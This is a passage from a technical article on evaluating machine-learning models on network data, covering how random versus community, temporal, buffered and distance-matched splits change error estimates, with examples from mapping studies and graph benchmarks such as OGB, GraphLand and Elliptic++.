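On the two triangles, the best test set of three nodes is a whole triangle, which cuts one link. If the test set must contain both classes, the split has to cut at least four links. Each triangle is a single class, so balancing the classes conflicts with keeping neighbours on the same side. An optimiser can show how many extra links each constraint cuts, but it can't remove the conflict.

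Real datasets have too many possible splits to check them all, and even listing the pairs of items takes a lot of compute. The H&M network, for example, has over a billion pairs of products. DataSAIL, which Roman Joeres, David Blumenthal and Olga Kalinina described in 2025 for molecular data such as drugs and proteins, first groups similar items into clusters. It then assigns whole clusters to the training and test sets using integer linear programming, a method for finding the best choice among whole-number options. Class balance can be one of the constraints. The resulting split has low similarity between the two sets, but not necessarily the lowest possible, because the items are clustered first.

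Similarity between features can reveal related pairs that the links miss, such as two posts with the same signature by an author who never replies to anyone. However, the split depends on how well the chosen similarity captures these relationships. If two papers share an unusual data source that neither the links nor the features record, the program may separate them. Minimising similarity between the two sides also makes the test deliberately hard, and nodes in the intended use may be closer to the training data than the test nodes are.

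### Validation inside the training set

Tuning on a random validation set can lead the analyst to choose a worse model, even if the final test set is kept separate from the training set. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, such tuning favoured a single neighbour over a vote of nine. A test on new groups would then correctly measure the chosen model's error as 40 per cent, but the vote of nine would have had a lower error.

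Nested validation uses the same kind of split at both levels:

1. Set aside a test fold, with a buffer if the design calls for one.
2. Divide the remaining training data by the same method, with the same buffer, and use the parts to compare settings.
3. Retrain on all the remaining training data with the best setting.
4. Score this model once on the test fold, and repeat the whole process for the other folds.

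In the example, an analyst who holds out whole groups in step 2 chooses the vote of nine and measures its error in step 4 as 26.7 per cent. Early stopping, which ends a neural network's training when its validation score stops improving, also needs a validation set of whole groups. With a random validation set, training can continue well after predictions for new communities begin to get worse.

The arrangement takes a lot of computing time, since five outer folds, four inner folds and ten candidate settings require 200 training runs, plus five for the final models. It also leaves fewer communities for training. A class needs members in at least three communities to appear in training, validation and test at once, and buffers around both the validation and the test nodes shrink the training set further. If that leaves too little data, trying fewer settings is better than going back to a random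 validation set.

Retraining in step 3 also brings labelled nodes closer to the test nodes if the validation region, which is added to the training data, lies between the training and test regions. The buffer around the test set must stay in place during retraining, or the final score will come from an easier test than intended.

### Checks before trusting a split

The name of a method is a poor guide to how well it separated the two sides of a particular network, so the separation is worth measuring. A simple measure is the share of all links that cross between training and test. Under a random split with 60 per cent of nodes in training and 20 per cent in the test set, this share is about 24 per cent (2 × 0.6 × 0.2). It is always low when the test set is small, however badly that set is separated. A more informative measure is the share of links touching a test node that lead to a training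 node. The table compares the two measures for three splits of the triangles.

| Test set | Share of all links that cross | Share of test nodes' links that cross | Distances to nearest training node | Label propagation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 1, 1 | 0% |
| A1 and A2 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 1, 1 | 0% |
| B1, B2 and B3 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 100% |

A single search outwards from all the training nodes gives the distance from each test node to its nearest training node. The whole distribution is more useful than the average, because a few remote nodes can raise the average even when most test nodes are next to the training set. Nodes with no path to any training node need a separate count. Tabulating the error at each distance takes almost no extra work and gives a first idea of how much the model depends on nearby labels. The same search can use distance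 between features, which helps to find unlinked copies and near-copies.

It is also worth checking whether the model's errors are still correlated across the split. Let e_i be the error at node i, measured as the actual value minus the prediction, with the average error subtracted. The check compares linked pairs that have one node on each side:

C = (average of e_i e_j over linked pairs with i in training and j in test) / (average of e_i² over all nodes)

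This is a version of Moran's I that counts only the links across the split. For classes, e_i can be 1 if the node belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, minus the predicted probability of that class. The errors on training nodes must come from models that did not train on those nodes or their neighbours. The inner folds of nested validation provide such models. Shuffling the errors among the nodes many times, as Arthur does for other statistics of this family, gives the range of values expected by chance.

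In the earlier example of communities with a correlation of 0.5, a model that always predicts the overall mean has errors equal to the labels. If all links lie inside communities, C is about 0.5 under a random split. Under a split by community, no links cross between the two sides, so C is undefined. The analyst can instead use pairs two or three links apart, but if no short path joins the two sides, they can only compare errors from different regions.

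If C is well above the values that shuffling produces, training labels still help predict the test errors at that distance, and a more flexible model could exploit this. Analysts can reasonably choose the buffer's radius by widening it until C falls within the shuffled range, as long as they check at each step how many training nodes remain, how many links those nodes have and which classes they cover.

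## Matching the split to the intended use

Testing with a buffer wide enough to remove all correlation between training and test errors measures how well a model predicts nodes far from any labelled one. This is appropriate only if people will use the model on such nodes. Cross-validation is unbiased when test nodes relate to the training data as future nodes will, so a split should place test nodes as far from the training nodes as the nodes in the intended use will be from labelled ones.

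### A split for each use

| Intended use | Test nodes | Labels available to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in labels missing at random | A random sample of the labelled nodes | The same share of nodes as in use |
| Labelling nodes as they join | Nodes that joined after a cut-off date | Labels recorded by the cut-off date |
| Predicting a new region or network | A whole region or network | None there, unless some will exist in use |

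When a model will be used to fill in missing labels, the share of nodes with labels matters as much as choosing the test nodes at random. If 10 per cent of a network's nodes have labels and every node has four links, an unlabelled node has a 34 per cent chance of having a labelled neighbour. Tenfold cross-validation trains on nine tenths of the labelled nodes, or 9 per cent of the network, so a test node has a 31 per cent chance of having a neighbour in the training set. With two folds the chance is only 19 per cent, and the score will tend to be pessimistic. On a fully labelled benchmark with four links per node, the common split with 60 per cent of nodes in training raises the chance to 97 per cent. An analyst would have to hide 90 per cent of the benchmark's labels to imitate the sparsely labelled network.

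If the model will be used on nodes that join the network later, each test node should have only the links it had when the prediction was due. In a citation network, this means keeping a test paper's references but removing the citations it received afterwards. The test period should be as long as the planned time between retrainings. If the model is retrained once a year, then by the end of that year it will be applied to many nodes whose neighbours also arrived after the cut-off and have no labels. If labels take six months to record, the training labels should stop six months before the test period begins. The validation set should come from the last period before the cut-off.

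For new territory, the analyst has to decide how large the held-out unit should be. One possible check is to enlarge the unit and see whether the error changes. In the elk data that Roberts and colleagues analysed, holding out whole animals was enough, since also requiring that home ranges in different folds did not overlap made no further difference. With web pages, an analyst could hold out communities of pages within universities, and then whole universities. If the errors agree, the communities give a more precise estimate because there are more of them. If the error rises, only whole universities are large enough.

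If the plan is to label twenty pages at each new university before running the model, the test should also give the model twenty labels from the held-out university. New universities may also have feature values that the training data lack. Roberts and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from dependence, and suggest also holding out ranges of the features when the model will have to extrapolate.

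### Generalized subgraph sampling

Many uses fall between these cases. For example, only some of next year's films will come from studios in the training data. Körner and Wrobel designed generalized subgraph sampling to match the test set to such a mix. The method relies on bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into containers of fixed capacity. The items here are groups of linked cases that have to stay together.

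An analyst can apply the idea to films and studios as follows:

1. Estimate q, the share of future films that will come from studios in the training data. Past releases give an estimate: count how many of one year's films came from studios with earlier films.
2. Choose the number of test films, n. Reserve q × n places for films from known studios and the rest for films from new ones.
3. Fill the places for new studios with whole studios whose film counts add up to the number of places. This is the packing step.
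4. Fill the other places with films drawn at random from the remaining studios, leaving each of these studios at least one film in training.
5. Train on all the films that are left.

If an analyst tests on 200 of Jensen and Neville's 1,383 films with q = 0.5, 100 of the test films come from whole studios and the other 100 are drawn at random. The analyst trains on all 1,183 remaining films. With q = 0, the test set contains only films from unfamiliar studios, which is the case that the original subgraph sampling covers.

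The same approach works for the earlier example, in which four in ten future nodes belonged to new communities. A test set with that mix would measure the model's average error on future nodes, 1.0, which neither a random split nor a split by whole communities does.

Körner and Wrobel tested their method on data from the Internet Movie Database. Matching the probability that a test film's studio also appears in the training data doesn't account for how many of that studio's films the model has seen, and one film is much less informative than fifty. Dividing the films between training and test sets is also harder when they share directors as well as studios, because the analyst then has to match four combinations of known or new studio and known or new director.

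### The dispute over maps

Map makers have argued about the same choice, because nearby places also tend to be alike. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) predicted the biomass of central African forests from satellite images, climate, terrain and soil. They used inventories of 11.8 million trees, combined into map cells of one square kilometre. In random tenfold cross-validation, the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass (R²) was 0.53. When they instead divided the cells into 44 geographical clusters and held out each in turn, R² fell to 0.14. The typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, compared with 82 for always predicting the average.

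A model given only each cell's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance from the training data. The satellite and climate variables mostly indicated where a cell was. A separate model could predict a cell's position from them to within about 25 kilometres. Ploton and colleagues conclude that random tests are "inherently invalid in a geospatial context".

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argued the opposite in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, that spatially separated tests are far too pessimistic. They treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 kilometre part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They sampled 500 cells, trained a model on them and compared each test's error estimate with the model's actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling layouts: a regular grid, a random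 scatter and clusters. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the grid and the random scatter, but too optimistic for the clusters. Holding out geographical blocks, or removing all training cells within 350 kilometres of the test cell, overestimated the error for all three layouts.

The distances explain much of this. With 500 cells scattered at random over an area of that size, an average map cell is about 28 kilometres from the nearest sampled one. The buffered test measured the error at more than 350 kilometres, but almost no cell on the map would be that far from a sample. In central Africa, the inventories formed dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, so a random test cell was much closer to training data than many of the forests that a map would have to cover. This made the random test optimistic, as it was with Wadoux and colleagues' clustered layout. Both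 sides therefore agree that random tests fail on clustered samples, and Ploton and colleagues are wrong only in applying that conclusion to every map.

Wadoux and colleagues prefer a probability sample, which means drawing new test locations from the area to be mapped, each with a known chance of selection. The average error on such a sample is an unbiased estimate for the map, however strongly neighbouring places resemble each other. A retailer that has labelled only its best-selling products could do the same by labelling 400 randomly chosen products from the rest and comparing the model's predictions with those labels. The model must not use the new labels to predict one another, since its predictions for the other unlabelled products would not have that help. This method does not work when the nodes do not exist yet or nobody can find out their labels.

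### Distance matching

A third position in the dispute is to choose a split in which test locations are about as far from the training data as the locations where the model will be used. In *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, Mila, Mateu and colleagues (2022) test one location at a time and remove training locations near it. They aim to make the share of test locations within any given distance of the training data equal to the share of map locations within that distance of a sample. The method removes little if the samples are scattered at random, so the test stays close to an ordinary one, but it removes more if they are clustered. One software implementation, *spatial nndm cv*, stops removing locations when only a minimum share of the data remains, even if the distances do not yet match.

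Training a new model for every test location is slow, so *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that uses folds. It divides the training locations into clusters and merges the clusters into folds, repeating this for up to 100 different numbers of clusters. Using fewer clusters gives longer test distances. The method keeps the folds with the smallest W, the area between the cumulative distributions of distances in testing and in use. With 4,000 strongly clustered locations, this reduced the computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

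In simulations with 100 sampled locations on the Iberian Peninsula, the method gave reasonably accurate error estimates for all five layouts tried. Estimates were further from the true error when W was larger, and W explained 66 per cent of the variation in that difference. In a second simulation, on European biomass, W explained only 28 per cent, and the estimates for strongly clustered samples were still too optimistic. The split with the smallest W is also not always the best choice. For strongly clustered samples, two folds gave the smallest W but overestimated the error, probably because each model trained on only about half of the data. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend four or five folds in that case.

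Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the Amazon experiment with four layouts. Distance matching gave reliable estimates when the samples were random, clustered or missing from some areas. When the model had to predict an entirely new region, every form of cross-validation was too optimistic, including holding out geographical blocks. The new region had conditions absent from the training data, which no split could reproduce. A spatially separated test can therefore overestimate or underestimate the error.

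For such cases, *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020) proposes limiting the claim to the model's area of applicability, the area where the cross-validated error holds on average. To find this area, the method measures how far each location's features are from those in the training data, giving more weight to features that matter more to the model. In the repeated Amazon experiment, the error estimates came closer to the true error when the researchers excluded predictions outside this area.

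### A version for networks

On a network, the number of links to the nearest labelled node can replace kilometres. The procedure needs the labelled nodes and the nodes to be predicted, or a stand-in for them such as last year's arrivals:

1. Search outwards from all labelled nodes at once, and record how many links separate each node to be predicted from the nearest one. Use only links that will exist at prediction time, and count nodes with no path to a label separately.
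2. Build several candidate sets of folds, from single nodes assigned at random through small communities to large ones.
3. For each candidate, hold out one fold at a time and record the distance from every test node to the nearest training node.
4. Compute W by adding up, over the distances r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the absolute difference between the share of test nodes within r links of a training node and the share of nodes in use within r links of a labelled one.
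5. Choose the candidate with the smallest W, check its class proportions and training size, and compute one score from the predictions of all folds together.

If no candidate matches well, the analyst can hold out larger regions or hide the labels of some training nodes near the test nodes. All numbers in the table are invented. The model's error is 10 per cent for nodes one link from a label, 20 per cent at two links and 40 per cent at three or more, and W counts "three or more" as three.

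| | One link | Two links | Three or more | W | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | 50% | 30% | 20% | – | 19.0% |
| Random folds | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.58 | 11.4% |
| Folds of small communities | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.05 | 19.5% |
| Folds of large communities | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.80 | 31.0% |

The random folds are optimistic by 7.6 percentage points, and the folds of large communities are pessimistic by 12. Wadoux and colleagues' criticism of spatial tests therefore applies to graph-aware splits whenever they place test nodes further from labels than the intended use will. Pessimism can have other causes, such as a smaller training set or a class that disappears from training, and matching distances does not remove them.

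The evidence is stronger for some parts of this procedure than for others. Researchers have used community folds and buffers on networks and found that accuracy tends to fall with distance from the training set. Körner and Wrobel's film experiments are the closest precedent for matching a test on linked data to its intended use. But the simulations that tested distance matching, and the finding that a smaller W goes with a better error estimate, come from work on maps. Applying them to networks is reasonable, though it still needs testing.

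Networks have no counterpart to the map coordinates that the 2024 method uses to assign adjacent clusters to different folds, so a network analyst would have to spread linked communities across folds instead. Distances are also much shorter in networks. In the H&M product network, nearly every product may be one or two links from a labelled one. If so, the share of a node's neighbours that have labels would be a better quantity to match than distance, because a product with one labelled neighbour out of 45 is harder to predict than one with 40 out of 45.

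### When the use is mixed or unknown

Distance matching requires knowing which nodes the model will predict. When that is uncertain, an analyst can report the error at each distance, as Ploton and colleagues did. They tested 1,000 randomly chosen cells one at a time, excluding training data within a buffer that ranged from 0 to 150 kilometres. R² was 0.50 without a buffer, about 0.15 at 50 kilometres and almost zero beyond 100. They replaced any test cell whose climate or satellite readings fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so that the decline would reflect distance rather than unfamiliar conditions. They then used the results to map the expected R² at every location, based on its distance from the nearest inventory.

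For a network, the equivalent is a table of errors by distance to the nearest labelled node or by number of labelled neighbours. Anyone with an expected mix of nodes can then calculate the average error for it:

expected error = Σ p_d × e_d

Here p_d is the share of nodes at distance d in the intended use and e_d is the measured error at that distance. With the invented errors of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent give an overall error of 5 + 6 + 8 = 19 per cent. The error would be 13 per cent with shares of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, and 33 per cent if most nodes were remote, with shares of 10, 20 and 70 per cent.

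The breakdown by distance also helps with choosing a model. Suppose a classifier that uses only text has an error of 22 per cent at every distance. With random folds, the network model's error is 11.4 per cent, about half as large, but in the intended use it is only three percentage points lower than the text classifier's. The text classifier is better for nodes three or more links from a label, so using it for those nodes and the network model for the rest would give an error of 15.4 per cent.

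Reweighting the random folds gives the same 19 per cent without a new split, but the estimate is less precise. If the folds contain 1,000 test nodes, 900 are one link from a label, 80 are two links away and only 20 are further. Each of those 20 counts 18 times as much as a node at one link. The weighted score is about as precise as one from 294 equally weighted nodes, even if the errors are independent. Folds with more remote nodes would therefore be better, even when the analyst plans to reweight.

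Brenning and Suesse (2026) developed this kind of weighting for maps in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*. They generate test cases with buffers of many different widths, so that every distance that occurs in use also occurs in the test, and suggest keeping at least about 80 per cent of the training data. They then weight the test cases so that each distance class has the same share in the test as in use. In simulations with 200 sampled locations, this removed the bias when the samples were clustered. Some bias remained when the sampling favoured one end of an environmental gradient along which the size of the errors also changed. Weights that matched both the gradient and the distances almost eliminated that bias.

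An example from Germany shows that an ordinary test can even be pessimistic. Half of the country's 503 nitrogen dioxide monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2 per cent of its area, where pollution is more variable and harder to predict. Error estimates weighted by distance and local conditions were typically 15 to 35 per cent lower than the others. However, the weights were so uneven that the 503 stations had an effective sample size of only about 63.

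Brenning and Suesse suggest graph distance as a measure of difficulty for networks, but their experiments all concern maps. On a network, test nodes may also need to match the intended prediction nodes in their number of links. Under a random split, a test node three links from any training node is usually that remote because it has few links of its own. A well-connected node in an unlabelled region may be just as far from a label but easier to predict, because its neighbours' features are available. Buffers can make well-connected test nodes remote from the training nodes, but in a dense network they soon use up the training data.

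Weighting test errors by distance to the nearest training node cannot give the error at distances that don't occur in the test set. If every test node is within three links of a training node, the score applies only to nodes within that distance, and the error for more distant nodes remains unknown.

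## How large the gap is in published comparisons

Several benchmarks report scores for the same type of model on a random split and on a split meant to imitate real use. On a 100-point scale, the gaps range from under two points to almost 60, and on one dataset the random split gives the lower score. Researchers train a separate model for each split, so the training nodes change along with the test nodes. The gaps therefore don't exactly measure the optimism defined earlier, which concerns one trained model.

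### The Open Graph Benchmark

Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020) published the first large set of such comparisons in *Open Graph Benchmark*. They considered random splits unrealistic, so they released large networks with fixed splits based on sales, species or time. On three of the networks, they also scored one model on a random split with the same proportions.

| Network and task | Realistic split | Model and measure | Random split | Realistic split score |
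|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products: product category | By sales rank | GraphSAGE, accuracy | 88.20 | 78.50 |
| ogbn-proteins: protein functions | By species | GraphSAGE, area under the ROC curve | 87.83 | 77.68 |
| ogbn-arxiv: subject area of a paper | By publication date | GCN, accuracy | 73.54 | 71.74 |

The first network links 2.4 million Amazon products that customers buy together. The best-selling 8 per cent form the training set, the next 2 per cent the validation set and the remaining 90 per cent the test set, because a shop would label its important products first. The error is 21.5 per cent on this split and 11.8 per cent on the random one, so a shop that labels its best sellers and relies on the random-split error would expect about half the errors it will get. The random-split error is, however, a fair estimate for a shop that labels a random 8 per cent of its products, so part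 of the gap comes from labelling only best sellers.

The protein network covers eight species and 112 functions. Splitting by species tests whether a model can predict functions in a species for which it has no labels, and the score from a random split overestimates that ability by ten points. The random-split score would suit a biologist filling in missing annotations in species already studied.

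The gap is only 1.8 points for computer science papers, when the model trains on papers up to 2017 and predicts those from 2019 onwards. New papers cite older ones, so many test papers probably still have labelled neighbours. The test is also lenient because the researchers ignored the direction of citations, so the model can use later papers that cite a test paper when making its prediction.

### Random and temporal splits in GraphLand

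The GraphLand collection allows a closer comparison, because its random and temporal splits both use 50 per cent of nodes for training, 25 per cent for validation and 25 per cent for testing. The temporal split puts the earliest nodes in the training set and the latest in the test set. A third setting uses the same temporal split but is inductive. The table gives the scores that Bazhenov and colleagues report for a Graph Transformer, a graph neural network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Scores are accuracy for the first three tasks, average precision for the next three and R² for the last four, all multiplied by 100.

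| Task | Random | Temporal | Temporal, inductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of an H&M product | 79.3 | 63.3 | 59.5 |
| Home region of a Pokec user | 50.1 | 25.1 | 17.2 |
| Topic of a website | 50.6 | 39.2 | 38.8 |
| Banned crowdsourcing workers | 60.3 | 34.2 | 22.9 |
| Creators of explicit art | 49.3 | 40.1 | 40.3 |
| Fraudulent websites | 19.7 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Price of an H&M product | 80.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
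| Advertisement click rate of a device (avazu-ctr) | 34.4 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Views of a Twitch streamer | 75.6 | 65.8 | 60.7 |
| Views of an art creator | 59.0 | 51.7 | 52.3 |

The temporal score is 7 to 26 points lower on nine of the ten tasks. Not all of this drop reflects worse predictions. Average precision measures how well a model ranks positive cases above the rest, and a random ranking scores about the share of positives in the test set. Among the crowdsourcing workers, that share is 21.8 per cent in the random test set and 8.6 per cent in the temporal one. The Graph Transformer scores 2.8 times the chance level on the random test set and 4 times on the temporal one, so the fall from 60.3 to 34.2 overstates how much worse its predictions became.

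The averages also change over time. For Twitch views, always predicting the training mean gives an R² of 0% on the random split but −22.3% on the temporal split. This implies that the later streamers' average differs from the training streamers' by almost half a standard deviation (√0.223 ≈ 0.47).

The exception is avazu-ctr, a network that links devices that often visit the same websites. Every model that used links scored higher on the temporal split than on the random split, while LightGBM, a decision-tree method that used only each device's own features, fell from 29.6 to 26.2. Neighbours therefore helped more with the later devices, though the published results do not show why. In the inductive setting, three of the four graph neural networks still scored above their random-split results.

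The temporal and inductive settings have the same test nodes and labels, so any difference between their scores comes from whether the later part of the network was available during training. Without it, the Graph Transformer scores eight points lower on Pokec and almost the same on website topics and the art platform.

### Splits built from the links alone

Many datasets have no dates or sales figures to split by. Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, proposed splits that need only the links. They compute one number per node and sort the nodes by it. They randomly divide the half with the highest values into a training set (30 per cent of all nodes), a validation set (10 per cent) and a familiar test set (10 per cent). The 40 per cent of nodes with the lowest values form the shifted test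 set, and the 10 per cent in between form a second validation set.

The popularity split uses PageRank, the long-run share of time that a random walker spends at each node if it follows random links and sometimes jumps to a random node. Training on the nodes with the highest values imitates a search engine that labels well-known pages first. The locality split uses personalised PageRank, where the walker's jumps always return to the same node, here the one with the highest ordinary PageRank. The training nodes then form a compact region, as if someone had collected the data by following links from one starting point.

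The density split uses the local clustering coefficient, the share of possible links between a node's neighbours that exist:

c = 2γ / (d(d − 1))

Here d is the node's degree and γ is the number of links among its neighbours. Nodes with high coefficients go into training. In the two triangles from earlier, A1 has a coefficient of 1 because its two neighbours are linked. A3 has three neighbours with one link among them, so its coefficient is 1/3. The density split would therefore test on A3 and B3, the two nodes that have a neighbour in the other class. The locality split, starting from A3 with a restart probability of 0.15, would train on the A triangle and test on the B triangle, whose class would be missing from training.

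The table shows how far the accuracy of a standard graph neural network fell between the familiar and the shifted test nodes.

| Network | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Computer | 10.0% | 22.0% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Photo | 8.5% | 30.9% | 3.6% |
| Coauthor CS | 3.1% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Coauthor Physics | 3.4% | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| CoraML | 3.9% | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| CiteSeer | 0.0% | 26.5% | 8.4% |
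| PubMed | 3.2% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| ogbn-products | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Average | 4.4% | 13.6% | 5.5% |

The locality split reduces performance most, both on average and on five of the eight networks. This fits the covariance argument, since nodes far from the training region share few influences with it. But the two test sets contain different nodes, and remote or poorly connected nodes may be harder to predict under any split. On ogbn-products, performance falls by less than 3 per cent under all three splits, whereas splitting the same network by sales rank produced a gap of almost ten points. The sales-rank split used a much smaller training set, and a product's popularity among buyers differs from its PageRank.

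Later work has adopted similar splits. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) compares twelve methods after training on the 60 per cent of labelled nodes with the most links and testing on the 20 per cent with the fewest. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) applies the density split to two GraphLand networks, but describes it as putting the dense neighbourhoods almost entirely in the test set, whereas the original split puts them in training. Scores from two "density splits" are therefore comparable only if both put the dense neighbourhoods in the same set.

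### When the ranking of models changes

An analyst who only wants to pick the best model can tolerate an optimistic score if it is equally optimistic for every candidate. This was nearly true in GraphLand's main comparison. On nine of the ten tasks, the model that led on the random split was still the best, or within 0.6 points of the best, in both temporal settings.

The tenth task concerned banned workers. GAT, another network that weights its neighbours, scored highest on the random split (63.8). GCN scored highest on the temporal split (46.7), and a version of LightGBM that also received summaries of the neighbours' features scored highest in the inductive setting (45.5). Most of the graph networks' temporal scores varied widely between runs, so their order on that split is uncertain.

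The structural splits also changed how some methods ranked. On the density split, Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of nodes, had the best average rank on the familiar nodes (1.9, against 3.1 for an ensemble of several networks). On the shifted nodes, the ensemble ranked better (2.0, against 3.3 for Mixup).

The best model can differ between splits even when neither split is biased. *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* compares random folds, folds that preserve class proportions, and folds that also balance the homophily of nodes. All three scatter the test nodes through the network, yet the best model differed among them on 8 of 15 datasets. When models perform similarly, small changes in the test set can change their ranking.

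The set of tasks can also change with the split. *Supervised learning is an accurate method for network-based gene classification* sets out two realistic tests for predicting gene functions. One trains on well-studied genes and tests on rarely studied ones, and the other tests on genes first annotated after a cut-off date. *Accurately Modeling Biased Random Walks on Weighted Graphs Using Node2vec+* (2021) used the first kind of test to compare two ways of computing node embeddings. On one of the protein networks, the newer method was significantly better in five-fold cross-validation, but not when the test genes were the least studied. However, the test on the least-studied genes left out every function with fewer than ten known genes in any part of the split, and the researchers suspect that these were the functions on which the methods differed.

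### Separating neighbours from the mix of nodes

A realistic split usually moves test nodes away from labelled ones and also changes what kinds of nodes the model trains and tests on. The ogbn-products results show how important the second change can be. A plain neural network that used only the product descriptions scored 75.54 per cent on the validation products, which sell almost as well as the training products, and 61.06 per cent on the less popular test products. GraphSAGE fell by slightly fewer points, from 92.24 to 78.50 per cent. Losing labelled neighbours cannot be the main reason for the plain network's fall, since it never used links. *Decoupled Prune-and-Reconstruct* (2026) attributes a shift in product category proportions to the difference in popularity.

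Neighbours may still have had an effect on GraphSAGE. Its error rose by a factor of 2.8, from 7.8 to 21.5 per cent, while the plain network's rose by a factor of 1.6. Whether the two models worsened equally depends on whether one compares percentage points or ratios. The validation products are not a random sample either, so neither model's fall in accuracy measures the difference between random and realistic splits.

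GraphLand has a better comparison of LightGBM trained on each node's own features with LightGBM trained on those features plus the averages, maxima and minima of the node's neighbours' features. The table gives the change in score from the random to the temporal split.

| Task | Own features only | With neighbours' features |
|---|---|---|
| H&M category | −15.2 | −14.6 |
| Pokec region | −1.0 | −6.6 |
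| Banned workers | −34.1 | −30.4 |
| Explicit art | −7.6 | −9.4 |
| H&M price | −10.4 | −8.4 |
| Click rate | −3.4 | +3.3 |
| Twitch views | −23.0 | −18.5 |
| Art creators' views | +6.5 | −7.9 |

On five of the eight tasks, the version without links lost more points, probably mainly because the nodes themselves changed. On Pokec, however, a user's own features barely help predict their region under either split, so the model loses accuracy mainly because friends become less useful for prediction. For the art creators' views, later users are easier to predict from their own features, but the gain from adding neighbours' features shrinks from 24 points to 10.

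These comparisons still use different test nodes. To isolate the effect of nearby training nodes, an analyst can keep the test nodes fixed and apply the earlier buffer check, which compares removing the training nodes near the test set with removing the same number at random. Here the two training sets should match in class mix and in age or popularity, as well as in number of links.

Repeating this comparison with test nodes typical of the intended use also shows the effect of the mix of test nodes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error on randomly drawn test nodes is 12 per cent with near training nodes and 18 per cent with distant ones, and that the errors on typical nodes are 17 and 26 per cent. The error is then 26 − 12 = 14 points higher in the intended use than in the random test. Distance accounts for 6 of these points if measured on the random nodes and 9 if measured on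 the typical ones, which leaves 8 or 5 for the mix. The split varies because distance raises the error more on typical nodes, so an analyst should report all four errors. In a strongly homophilous network, the matching may fail because few distant nodes belong to the right class.

None of the benchmarks above used this full design, but some studies have used parts of it. The 2024 work on topology awareness varied which nodes in a single network had labels, and Ploton and colleagues varied the width of the buffer around their test cells. Khosla varied only the links available at prediction time. This isolates the value of neighbours' features but not the value of nearby training labels.

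Without such controls, the cause of a large gap can remain unknown. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026), replacing a random split of card transactions with a chronological one cut the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.85 to 0.51 for XGBoost, another tree-based method, and from 0.65 to 0.31 for a graph neural network. The researchers note that the test transactions changed too. They suspect that the random split put transactions from the same card in both the training and test sets, but did not test this by holding out whole cards.

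### Bitcoin addresses and transactions

The largest gap comes from an attempt to find Bitcoin addresses that criminals use. Elliptic++ is a public dataset of addresses, each with 55 features that summarise its transactions, and its original train-test split ignores time. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) instead trains on addresses that first appeared up to March 2017 and tests on those that appeared later that year. The score is F1, which combines the share of flagged addresses that are illicit with the share of illicit addresses that are flagged.

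| Model | Original split | Temporal split | Temporal split, features recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.257 | 0.291 |
| Logistic regression | 0.110 | 0.288 | 0.285 |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, lost its whole advantage over logistic regression. Illicit addresses make up 5.4 per cent of the training period and 5.3 per cent of the test period, so a change in class proportions does not explain the fall. The way the features were calculated does not explain it either. The original features cover each address's whole history, including transactions after the training period, but when Liang and colleagues recomputed them with a cut-off, only 1.45 per cent of training addresses changed. The forest's score rose slightly, by about as much as it varied between runs.

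Neither model used links between addresses, so neither could use labelled neighbours directly. Liang and colleagues suggest that the forest matched test addresses to patterns from the same period. This is possible because the features include the positions in the Bitcoin ledger of each address's first and last transactions, which date its activity. These features may help only within one period, as clothes in Zhu's webcam images identified people only on the day of the photograph. Rerunning the forest without the two position features would show how much it relied on them. The temporal score is the right estimate for a system that must flag new addresses, while the original split is closer to the task of labelling the remaining addresses from a period that investigators have already studied.

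Logistic regression's improvement is harder to interpret. Both models flag an address when its predicted probability exceeds 0.5. On the temporal split, logistic regression found 52 per cent of illicit addresses rather than 6 per cent, but a smaller share of the addresses it flagged were illicit. This kind of change can raise a model's F1 even if the model ranks addresses no better.

Access to the test period during training can also lower a score, as in one experiment on the original Elliptic dataset, whose nodes are transactions. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, trained GraphSAGE on either the whole network or the training period only, using the same ten random seeds and otherwise identical settings. F1 was 0.294 with the whole network and 0.689 with the training period alone. Nearby labels cannot explain the difference, because the network consists of 49 time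 slices with no links between them, so no test transaction has a path to a labelled training transaction. Earlier studies that trained on the whole network reported F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.77, which suggests something particular to Maganti's set-up contributed to the low figure.

The ranking of the models also changed. When training used random batches drawn from the whole network, a plain neural network scored 0.744 and GraphSAGE scored 0.697. When training was restricted to the earlier period, GraphSAGE scored higher, with 0.688 against 0.549. All four scores are likely to be somewhat optimistic if Maganti used the same stopping rule throughout, because that rule was based on F1 in the test period.

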